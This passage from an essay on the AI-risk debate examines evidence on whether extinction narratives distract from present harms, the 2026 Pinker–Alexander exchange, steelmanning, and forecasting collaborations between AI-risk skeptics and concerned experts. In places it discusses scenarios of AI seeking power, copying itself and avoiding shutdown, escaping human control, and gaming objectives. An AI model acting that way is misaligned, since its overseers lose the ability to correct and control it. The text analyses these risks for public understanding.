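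| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, points toward distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The published figures for the third experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 on the ten-point scale. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

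The paper's title says that these narratives "do not distract", but its results section reports no "consistent evidence" that they do. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. A blogger alarmed about AI wrote in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments tested only one way distraction might happen.

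Participants read five headlines once and answered questions right away, so the results may not reflect the effect of months of coverage. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential-risk group doesn't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about biased software. And a person can rate two risks highly at once, while a legislature that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted.

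There is a little evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues, who found the distraction argument largely unsupported, cite a 2023 analysis finding that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding. But it's hard to know whether they would have received more if nobody had talked about extinction.

### Paid, biased or in denial

Writers alarmed about AI also use motive against skeptics. While defending the companies, Alexander adds in parentheses that Yann LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company" and says he isn't worried. The remark hints at a financial motive without asserting one. But Alexander's defense of Amodei applies almost as well to LeCun. LeCun was making the same case in 2019, before he ran that company, though he already worked for Facebook. Readers can assess his argument that designers can add safeguards to Stuart Russell's coffee robot without considering who pays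 him.

One of Richards's co-authors, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. His job is a reason to check the article's statement that AI's carbon emissions are minuscule compared with those of computing as a whole, but it doesn't refute the point that governments can pass only so many laws. Likewise, the objections that Swoboda and co-authors raise to the distraction argument may be right even though one of the co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

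A charge of denial is harder to answer than a charge of bias. Roman Yampolskiy and his co-author classify people who dismiss the danger as "denialists", which attributes their opinion to a failure to face facts. Skeptics can't escape the label by arguing, because someone in denial would argue too. Alarmed researchers have the same problem when critics describe them as members of a cult.

### The September 2026 backlash

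After Coxon's resignation, motive became a theme of American politics. On September 14 President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that the Trump adviser David Sacks attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to work out how time and money can do the most good. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, found that the administration was casting the movement's supporters as the enemy.

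Curi and Caputo obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House. In it, the adviser says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline", names Amodei as one of the network's builders, and accuses the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare. Being wrong about animal welfare would not make the movement wrong about AI. The memo's better point is that the movement and AI safety are connected. Scribner mentions that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that Time found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Amodei denies being a member.

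The same ties can support opposite accusations. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) presents them as a premeditated effort to win support for a slowdown, while *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement is too close to AI companies to stop them. According to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics also turned the distraction charge around, calling the attack on effective altruism a distraction from public concern about AI. Much of the public seemed unconvinced by talk of a hoax. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60 percent of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

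In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on the website Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) argued that the AI industry was helping to drive the backlash. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Posts using each line spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups such as the industry-backed Leading the Future.

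This is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest took part, but weaker evidence that they acted together. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, so it would have drawn a burst of criticism without any coordination. Johnston also selected accounts because they were promoting the narrative, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. He reports that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily too. The memo and the meme campaign are stronger evidence of coordination, but they point to Trump's political allies more than to AI companies.

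Johnston has a stake in the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that puts public pressure on AI companies, as he describes in the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI is trying to silence its critics*. OpenAI had subpoenaed the group. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the company was looking for conflicts of interest or links to competitors among its critics, and said this was part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. So OpenAI was investigating its critics' motives before Johnston looked into those of the critics' opponents. His stake is a reason to check how he sorted the tweets, but not to ignore them, since they were public. He also concedes that well-funded groups promote the case for AI risk and deserve skepticism.

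One of his nine lines of attack is that existing liability laws can do what new regulation would do. Unlike "doomer cult", this is an argument about policy, and proof that the industry had paid for every tweet would not refute it.

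## The Pinker–Alexander exchange of 2026, claim by claim

Scott Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had disagreed about AI for years, soon joined the September 2026 quarrel over motives. On September 20 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate anywhere, at any time. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He compared himself to a duelist who fires into the ground, and argued that debates with an audience vote reward zingers and are no way to find the truth. He then gave his reasons for doubting that AI will destroy humanity.

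In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on October 6, Alexander (2026) agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable". He then addressed Pinker's arguments in order. Pinker replied on November 23 with a piece that takes 52 minutes to read. Each man describes the other's views, and readers can check those descriptions against the other's record.

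### What Pinker had argued before

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker dismissed the idea of an omniscient and omnipotent AI. He gave fuller reasons in June 2022 on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. Pinker, Aaronson, Alexander and several others had been arguing by email about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and whether larger models would stop making its silly mistakes. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains Pinker's essay, Aaronson's response and Pinker's reply.

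Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argued that a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and someone has to build it into the system. That is close to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Pinker drew from it the reassuring conclusion that he should expect no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

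Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define superintelligence but thought he could give an example, a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. He argued that the simulation, given what Einstein knew in 1904, would discover special relativity within hours. Together with sped-up copies of other geniuses, it would soon do most of the world's important thinking.

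Pinker replied that Einstein's genius did not extend to many other fields, and that speed helps less than people imagine. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol doubles the number of candidates, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can handle theories only about ten symbols longer. Aaronson called this a switcheroo, because his simulated Einstein already had the real one's talent for finding shortcuts and didn't search blindly.

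Pinker's other, better reply was that science needs experiments, and a faster mind still has to wait for them. If waiting takes up a tenth of a project, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project only about ten times faster. Pinker was right that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold, but a tenfold speedup would still transform the world.

He also listed dangers he took seriously, including mass unemployment, data systems that sort people unfairly, and machines that help criminals deceive people. He expected each to need its own mix of policies and technical fixes, as falls, fires and drownings do.

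### Intelligence and omniscience

Pinker writes in his open letter that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to people to AI, with a superintelligence "consisting of perfect omniscience" at the end of the scale.

Alexander holds the first half of this view but not the second. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. But he expects progress to level off eventually, and says only that nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below the human level.

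Under the four-question test, Pinker's sentence is therefore a straw man if it is aimed at Alexander. It also attributes the view to doom scenarios in general without naming anyone who expects omniscience, which makes it a hollow man unless he can point to someone who does. The word "omniscience" matters because Pinker's objection about observation and experiment rules out only a machine that knows everything.

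Pinker also objects that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others. This objection still applies after the correction. It challenges the idea of a single scale, which Alexander defends.

### Alexander's appeal to *g*

Alexander defended the single scale by appealing to Pinker's own work. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical pattern behind this *g*, or general intelligence. Alexander wrote that Pinker had "ably written" about how the claim that intelligence is a "mysterious fluid", though seemingly absurd, holds for humans.

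Pinker had defended *g* without treating it as a fluid. In July 2022 Aaronson asked him, on behalf of the writer Sarah Constantin, why someone who accepted *g* in people would refuse to extrapolate it beyond them. In his answer, published in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker called *g* a statistical construct, "completely irrelevant to AI", and compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well also have a better sound system, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can design a supercar by extrapolating it.

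Alexander's remark about the fluid is therefore a minor misstatement. In the same sentence he reduces the claim to a correlation between abilities, which Pinker accepts. He also anticipates the objection that *g* may be a human quirk, and cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He says AI models show such a pattern too, in that those best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in these skills.

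Pinker's car analogy can explain some of that. Newer models have more computing power and data, just as expensive cars have better parts throughout. But a carmaker has to install the sound system separately, whereas many of the models' skills seem to develop together. Alexander's argument requires only that developers can keep improving many abilities at once, whether or not *g* is a mechanism, and Pinker's analogy gives little reason to think they can't.

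### The paperclip maximizer as the typical case

In his open letter, Pinker stands by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximizer that uses our bodies as raw material. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about such a machine, so this isn't a hollow man. Pinker also doesn't say that Alexander believes in it.

The problem is the word "most", because the paperclip maximizer is a weak man when used as evidence about the whole field. In 2022 Pinker had similarly described a "standard scenario" in which people give an AI one absurdly general goal, such as curing cancer, and overlook the side effects. Introductory pages do tell that story, but Joseph Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume a machine with a single goal, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require a rogue machine.

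Pinker did give an argument for calling most scenarios preposterous. Evolution gave people many goals that they trade off against each other, and in his definition of intelligence, attaining a goal is shorthand for balancing several. A machine that did this would have less reason to turn the planet into paperclips. This is a fair objection to scenarios about a single all-consuming goal, but it doesn't do much to rule out a machine that balances several goals, some of which its developers never intended, like the system that learned to collect keys it couldn't use. To show that most scenarios are preposterous, Pinker would have to examine ones with that kind of machine too.

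In November he chose a more suitable target, a detailed scenario with Alexander's name on it.

### The end of the world in 2027

Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker quotes the passage accurately and identifies it as the "race" ending. He also reports that Alexander puts the probability of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

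Pinker next writes that Alexander "has not given dates", but that 2027, "about six weeks from now", is the most likely year according to the scenario's authors. He adds that "mercifully" their medians were somewhat later. Because this comes straight after the odds of extinction, it can only suggest, wrongly, that they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human extinction. It was their most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and Pinker's own opening quotation puts extinction three years later.

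He names the authors and misstates their view, even though he includes the mode-median distinction that several newspapers missed. The date matters to his joke about the next six weeks, but much less to his skepticism, since someone who thinks no AI will ever exterminate humanity would be just as skeptical about 2030. The bigger risk is that readers will repeat the date and declare *AI 2027* refuted on January 1, 2027.

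*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice, gives Alexander's estimate of the odds as 25 to 30 percent, which is within Pinker's range. It also quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". The criticism is fair, and Carlsmith had said much the same about his own estimate. But even if Alexander's figure is only a mood, that is no reason to replace it with a number near zero.

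### Pinker's forecasts

Alexander accuses Pinker of making the same mistake with each new GPT model: "you seem to have believed it was implausible that AI would get more intelligent".

Alexander's clearest example comes from the 2022 debate. The psychologist Gary Marcus had shown that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to get these right, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. This is a fair paraphrase of Pinker, who had asked whether Alexander was right that each bigger model would avoid the last one's blunders and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 could answer the trophy question, and Alexander notes that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids.

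The general accusation is broader than this example supports. In the same essay, Pinker predicted better and better gadgets and admitted that neural networks had already refuted his intuitions about what they could do. A month later he wrote that he would have expected AI to overtake human drivers years earlier, so on that subject he had been too optimistic. In a 2023 interview that Alexander quotes, Pinker doubted that ChatGPT would improve "exponentially", which isn't the same as doubting that it would improve.

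Alexander exaggerates a view that Pinker partly held, but Pinker's forecast about the blunders was still wrong. His doubt about exponential improvement also looks weak now that METR has found that progress at Anthropic is speeding up.

It does rescue a different part of his argument. Pinker wrote in 2022 that even if larger models avoided the blunders, this wouldn't show that they were approaching general intelligence or that people use language the way GPT does. To refute that, a critic has to show that the models' abilities are general, not just that they avoided the blunders. Alexander's evidence about skills that improve together partly shows this. It also counts against Pinker's claim, also from 2022, that AI's successes come from engineering directed at one problem at a time.

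### The alleged personal attacks

In a second post on September 20, Alexander described Pinker's "main contributions to the mass discourse" as insults that Pinker had made or repeated. Alexander's examples included the claims that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, that they are paranoid, and that others should laugh them out of the room.

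Pinker replied that he had never criticized or publicly disagreed with Alexander, let alone called him paranoid, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

The first part of the denial is mildly false, because "Perhaps, though I doubt it" was a public disagreement that named Alexander. The distinction between ideas and people is sound, but Pinker hasn't always kept to it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), whose introduction calls him harsh, quotes him as saying that the community worried about AI shares "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. The habit is piling one dubious assumption on another in a long chain of abstract reasoning. That is a real objection to arguments with many premises, but the remark about membership adds nothing to it.

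None of this amounts to the insults on Alexander's list. The nearest thing in the 2022 debate is Pinker's complaint that people imagine an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". He overlooks the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on such a lust, but he is describing a mistake about machines and doesn't say that only men make it. Alexander's charge is also hard to assess because it includes the words "or to boost other people saying". Sharing an article isn't the same as writing it, and only the shared posts could show what Pinker endorsed.

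The phrase "main contributions" is easier to judge. Pinker had published arguments about AI risk in a book and in two long exchanges with Aaronson. If those count, Alexander's description leaves out Pinker's best writing on the subject and keeps his worst, as a weak man does. Alexander could reply that few people read the exchanges and many more saw the posts.

Pinker criticized "parts of" a movement, and Alexander, who belongs to it, heard an attack on himself. Alexander's 2014 essay on weak men had explained why such remarks hurt people they aren't aimed at. Pinker had been attacked too. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) quotes the writer Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, urging readers to search Pinker's book for errors that Pinker had "perhaps intentionally concealed".

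### What they still disagree about

By Robbins's account, both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose banning it, though in the same piece Alexander foresees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. Their remedies also differ. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power.

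Aaronson had identified the main disagreement in July 2022, when he asked Pinker to imagine devices that do everything important much better than people can. He asked whether Pinker thought such devices wouldn't exist for thousands of years, or that they might come soon but would be no cause for worry because they would still be tools.

Pinker's reply was mostly about cost and demand. He argued that nobody sells the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners predicted in the 1960s because they would be very hard to build and hardly worth having. He saw just as little reason to duplicate a whole human being when a good automated translator or driver would do. Aaronson answered that a 19th-century skeptic could have said the same about a single device for talking to friends, playing music and managing money. The skeptic would have been right that it was hard to build, but smartphones now do all three.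 Since the exchange, the spread of general-purpose models has favored Aaronson and Alexander on this point.

Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether such machines would escape human control. Robbins reports that Pinker sees AI's dependence on chips and electricity as a safeguard, because people make both. Alexander expects people to hand over that control themselves. Better AI models do little to settle the disagreement, because the outcome depends on what companies and governments let the models run.

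## What steelmanning achieves and where it misleads

Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander each attacked claims that the other hadn't quite made. A critic can avoid that by finding out what the opponent believes. Steelmanning is different because the critic repairs the mistakes in the opponent's argument, fills its gaps and then answers the improved version. The aim is to find out whether the conclusion is true, and one person's bad argument for it is only weak evidence that it's false.

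Suppose a skeptic writes that computers can't be dangerous because they have no testosterone. A reader worried about AI can refute this in a sentence. The steelmanned version is that a drive to take power has to come from somewhere, and that nobody has shown that ordinary training produces one. This is much harder to answer, and the reader would learn something by trying.

Zack Davis defends steelmanning in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024) by comparing it to programming. When a colleague suggests a change to his code, he often accepts it with changes of his own, and he sees no reason to treat criticism of his ideas differently.

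A commenter under *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad* gives a reason for steelmanning that applies especially to AI. People tend to keep reading arguments for AI risk only if they find the first ones convincing, so those who know the literature best may be biased toward believing it. A sensible skeptic's objection may look naive only because the skeptic stopped reading early, and repairing it could recover a good point. The commenter also suggests paying reasonable skeptics to study the arguments in depth.

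### Whose argument is it?

In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger considers steelmanning useful for brainstorming but a poor habit for most arguments. Improving a person's belief misstates what that person actually believes. He would rather have people try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests and look for cruxes, which are facts that would change someone's mind.

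Bensinger quotes two people who disliked being steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, complained in 2017 that improved versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison". A critic can easily weaken an argument by removing the premise that sounds silliest, because the argument may depend on it.

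Bensinger explains in the comments that the topic can change without anyone noticing because people use "argument" loosely for both the reasons and the conclusion. A critic who finds better reasons for a claim is still discussing that claim, but replacing it with a more plausible one changes the topic. Bensinger thinks the habit does the most damage to views that rest on unfamiliar background assumptions.

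### From loss of control to misuse

Joseph Carlsmith's argument rests partly on the assumption that an AI would seek power for its own purposes. A generous reader who can't believe this might decide that Carlsmith's real point must be that criminals will use AI to build weapons. That version sounds more reasonable because everyone already knows that criminals exist.

Misuse of AI is a serious worry in its own right. *Does AI Dream of Domination?* (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton warns about both misuse and rogue AI. The essay calls misuse "immediate and tangible" and rogue AI "speculative", but it examines rogue AI separately. The generous reader instead replaces the worry about rogue AI with the worry about misuse.

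The misuse story is about an AI that does what its user wants, while Carlsmith's is about one that doesn't, so the same discovery can make one danger look smaller and the other look larger. For example, a method that made a model obey whoever was using it would reduce the risk Carlsmith describes but increase the risk of misuse. A filter that refuses requests for weapon designs would hinder criminals but leave Carlsmith's premises about as likely as before. A reader who supported the filter might wrongly believe that it addressed Carlsmith's concern, and a skeptic who showed that criminals lack the necessary laboratories might wrongly believe that this refuted his argument.

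The reader can avoid the confusion by presenting the misuse argument as their own. Yudkowsky suggests saying, in effect, "I reject your reason for this conclusion but accept the conclusion for another reason. Is that enough for us to move on?" He adds that the other person may say no. The two can probably move on if they are deciding whether a government should pay for tests of AI models, but they can't if they are deciding what the tests should look for.

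### What the defenders answer

In the comments under Bensinger's post, a defender of steelmanning describes arguing about free will with a religious person for over an hour before finding that the other person already agreed with the main point and objected only to the defender's wording. The defender thinks that trying early on to restate the point in religious terms would have saved most of the hour.

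Davis goes further and says he usually cares more about the world than about other people's beliefs. He couldn't pass an ideological Turing test for believers in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think he needs to. He concedes that people who believe they are steelmanning sometimes build worse arguments than the originals, and he calls asking them to attempt the Turing test first a "crucial remedy" in those cases. A commenter under Davis's post asked how anyone could steelman ideas without understanding them.

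Another commenter there proposed using steelmanning for positions and the ideological Turing test for people. This distinction settles most of the dispute. Someone deciding whether AI is dangerous should look for the best objection, whoever holds it, while someone reviewing Carlsmith's report should answer what Carlsmith wrote. Even Yudkowsky allows steelmanning for readers who know an idea only from the media and don't know what its informed supporters think. Most people encounter the idea of AI catastrophe this way.

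### Iron men

Steelmanning can also be unfair to third parties. Scott Aikin and John Casey, who call an improved argument an iron man, give an example in *Don't Feed The Trolls*. In a 2012 television interview, Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a leading Republican, how his party's opposition to tax increases fitted with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had done so. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that tax rates were much lower after Reagan's cuts, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The blogger's claim was easier to defend than Cantor's, but Cantor hadn't made it, and putting it in place of his made Stahl's accurate correction look like a mistake.

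Suppose a campaigner repeats the story that an Air Force drone killed its operator in a simulation, and a skeptic replies that no such simulation took place. A defender then says the campaigner only meant that a machine has a reason to disable anyone who might stop it from scoring. That is Stuart Russell's argument, and it's a good one. But the campaigner made a factual claim and the skeptic was right about it, so the defender has wrongly made the skeptic seem to have missed the point.

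Aikin and Casey think it is a fallacy to build an iron man in four situations:

1. The repaired argument clearly isn't likely to be relevant or successful.
2. Repairing and answering it would take too long when more important issues are waiting.
3. Taking this speaker seriously would encourage more bad arguments.
4. The repair makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

The fourth applies to both Cantor and the drone. The first is risky in arguments about AI, because someone who finds the idea of an AI takeover absurd will think it clear that no repair could succeed and won't attempt one. Aikin and Casey report in *OSSA Day 3* that the logician James Freeman largely agreed with their thesis but criticized their examples.

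### Attempts at an ideological Turing test

A proper ideological Turing test needs judges from the side being imitated, or at least judges who don't know which statements are genuine. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes one on American party politics. Researchers randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to write 100 words explaining why they belonged to one party or the other, so some had to pretend. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for telling the real ones from the fakes. The study found that each side could imitate the other convincingly. But a short statement of party loyalty is easier to fake than a case for or against AI catastrophe, and Bensinger wants people to reproduce an opponent's reasoning as well as the way the opponent talks.

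Attempts to present the other side's case about AI have been less strict. On the forum LessWrong, a writer who rejects the skeptics' arguments about AI risk set them out as persuasively as possible and invited skeptics to improve them, but no panel judged the result. One worried reader had hoped to learn why so many intelligent people weren't worried. The reader thought the post captured what skeptics say but felt even further from understanding them, and could imagine holding their views only through wishful thinking. Another reader rebutted one of the arguments. Neither reported changing their estimate of the risk. Neither was a skeptic, so they couldn't say whether the post described skeptics' views correctly.

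### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some specialists and others superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Critics suggested that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough. The institute later put skeptics and worried experts in direct contact.

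The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* explains that the project recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks, participants read, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls in which they summarized each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

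The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats humans at more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
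| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The estimates barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them said the reason was the public and political response to AI that spring, not anything the skeptics had said. At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2 percent, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4 percent.

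Part of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The institute counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. If AI took permanent control but people remained numerous and comfortable, Carlsmith would very probably call that an existential catastrophe, but the institute would not.

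The institute concluded that both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. The evidence for that is good but incomplete. In a final survey, both groups listed many of the same arguments for each side. However, some participants said that the other group had misunderstood them, and a commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's arguments omitted the first one, that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. The skeptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Carlsmith's and Yudkowsky's arguments differ in the same way.

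### The questions behind the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown without help. For example, someone who put the overall risk at 20 percent might give such a finding a 35 percent chance. Their risk estimate would rise to 28 percent if the finding came and fall to about 16 percent if it didn't. Shifts of this size are typical of a strong crux for the concerned group.

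Even so, resolving one of the top cruxes would be expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap. Arithmetic explains some of this. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already averages 0.1 percent.

Many of the two groups' cruxes also differed. The concerned group's cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics looked for lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither group would have learned much from faster economic growth, a common topic in public arguments.

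Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The skeptics and the concerned group agreed that very capable AI was coming this century and gave similar odds of severe harm over a thousand years. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The skeptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group began with the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

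Many of the skeptics found their own estimates of the risk worryingly high, and one said that even a 1 percent risk would be high. Someone who steelmanned them by raising their estimates to make them sound responsible would have missed that they already thought a small probability mattered.

Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of researchers who had worked with their opponents said someone's beliefs had changed, 24 percent said no one's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Many had come to see more precisely when each theory held.

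Forecasting records don't yet show whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the questions that resolve in 2030 should show whether people who predict well over five to eight years also hold different views about long-term risks.

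### Rivals write a joint text

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, and hard to find a middle ground between their worldview and that of *AI 2027*. Yet in November 2025 they published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Each side could therefore correct the other's description of its position before publication.

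The essay lists eleven points of agreement, and the most useful are conditional. Both sides use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI would have to learn slowly from the real world.

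Both sides also agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They want independent audits, whistleblower protections and no AI in autonomous control of critical systems. But they disagree about what would happen if alignment failed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to help manage AI's effects.

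The joint essay corrected at least one description of Narayanan and Kapoor's views. The AI Futures Project had earlier described the AI in Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario as staying feeble. The joint essay says they think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, leaving people with jobs such as controlling the AI.

The essay, published in *Asterisk*, gives no sign that either side changed its estimates because of the other. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, but they attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and, according to *Asterisk*, were surprised to find none.

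One of the agreements was that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely", and in 2026 Lifland and his colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again.

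## Effects on researchers

The participants in those projects spent weeks learning what their opponents believed. Most AI researchers work on other things, and many probably first encountered the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe in a film or a headline. A distorted version of the argument could affect them in four ways. Ridicule from colleagues could deter them from studying the subject. They could reject the argument because they know only a caricature of it. Those who make the most dramatic claims could be rewarded with publicity, and those who have seen colleagues quoted out of context could decide to say less.

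### Denial and ridicule

Stuart Russell describes an early period of denial in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). One of his examples is a 2016 report by a panel of specialists for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. "Unlike in the movies", the panel wrote, no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon or probably even possible. Russell knew of no earlier case of serious AI researchers publicly calling superhuman AI impossible, and he found it strange when the field was advancing so fast. The panel was plainly responding to the films, but that doesn't prove that the films caused the denial. Its members may have wanted to calm the public, and Russell, who chose the example, is himself a party to the dispute.

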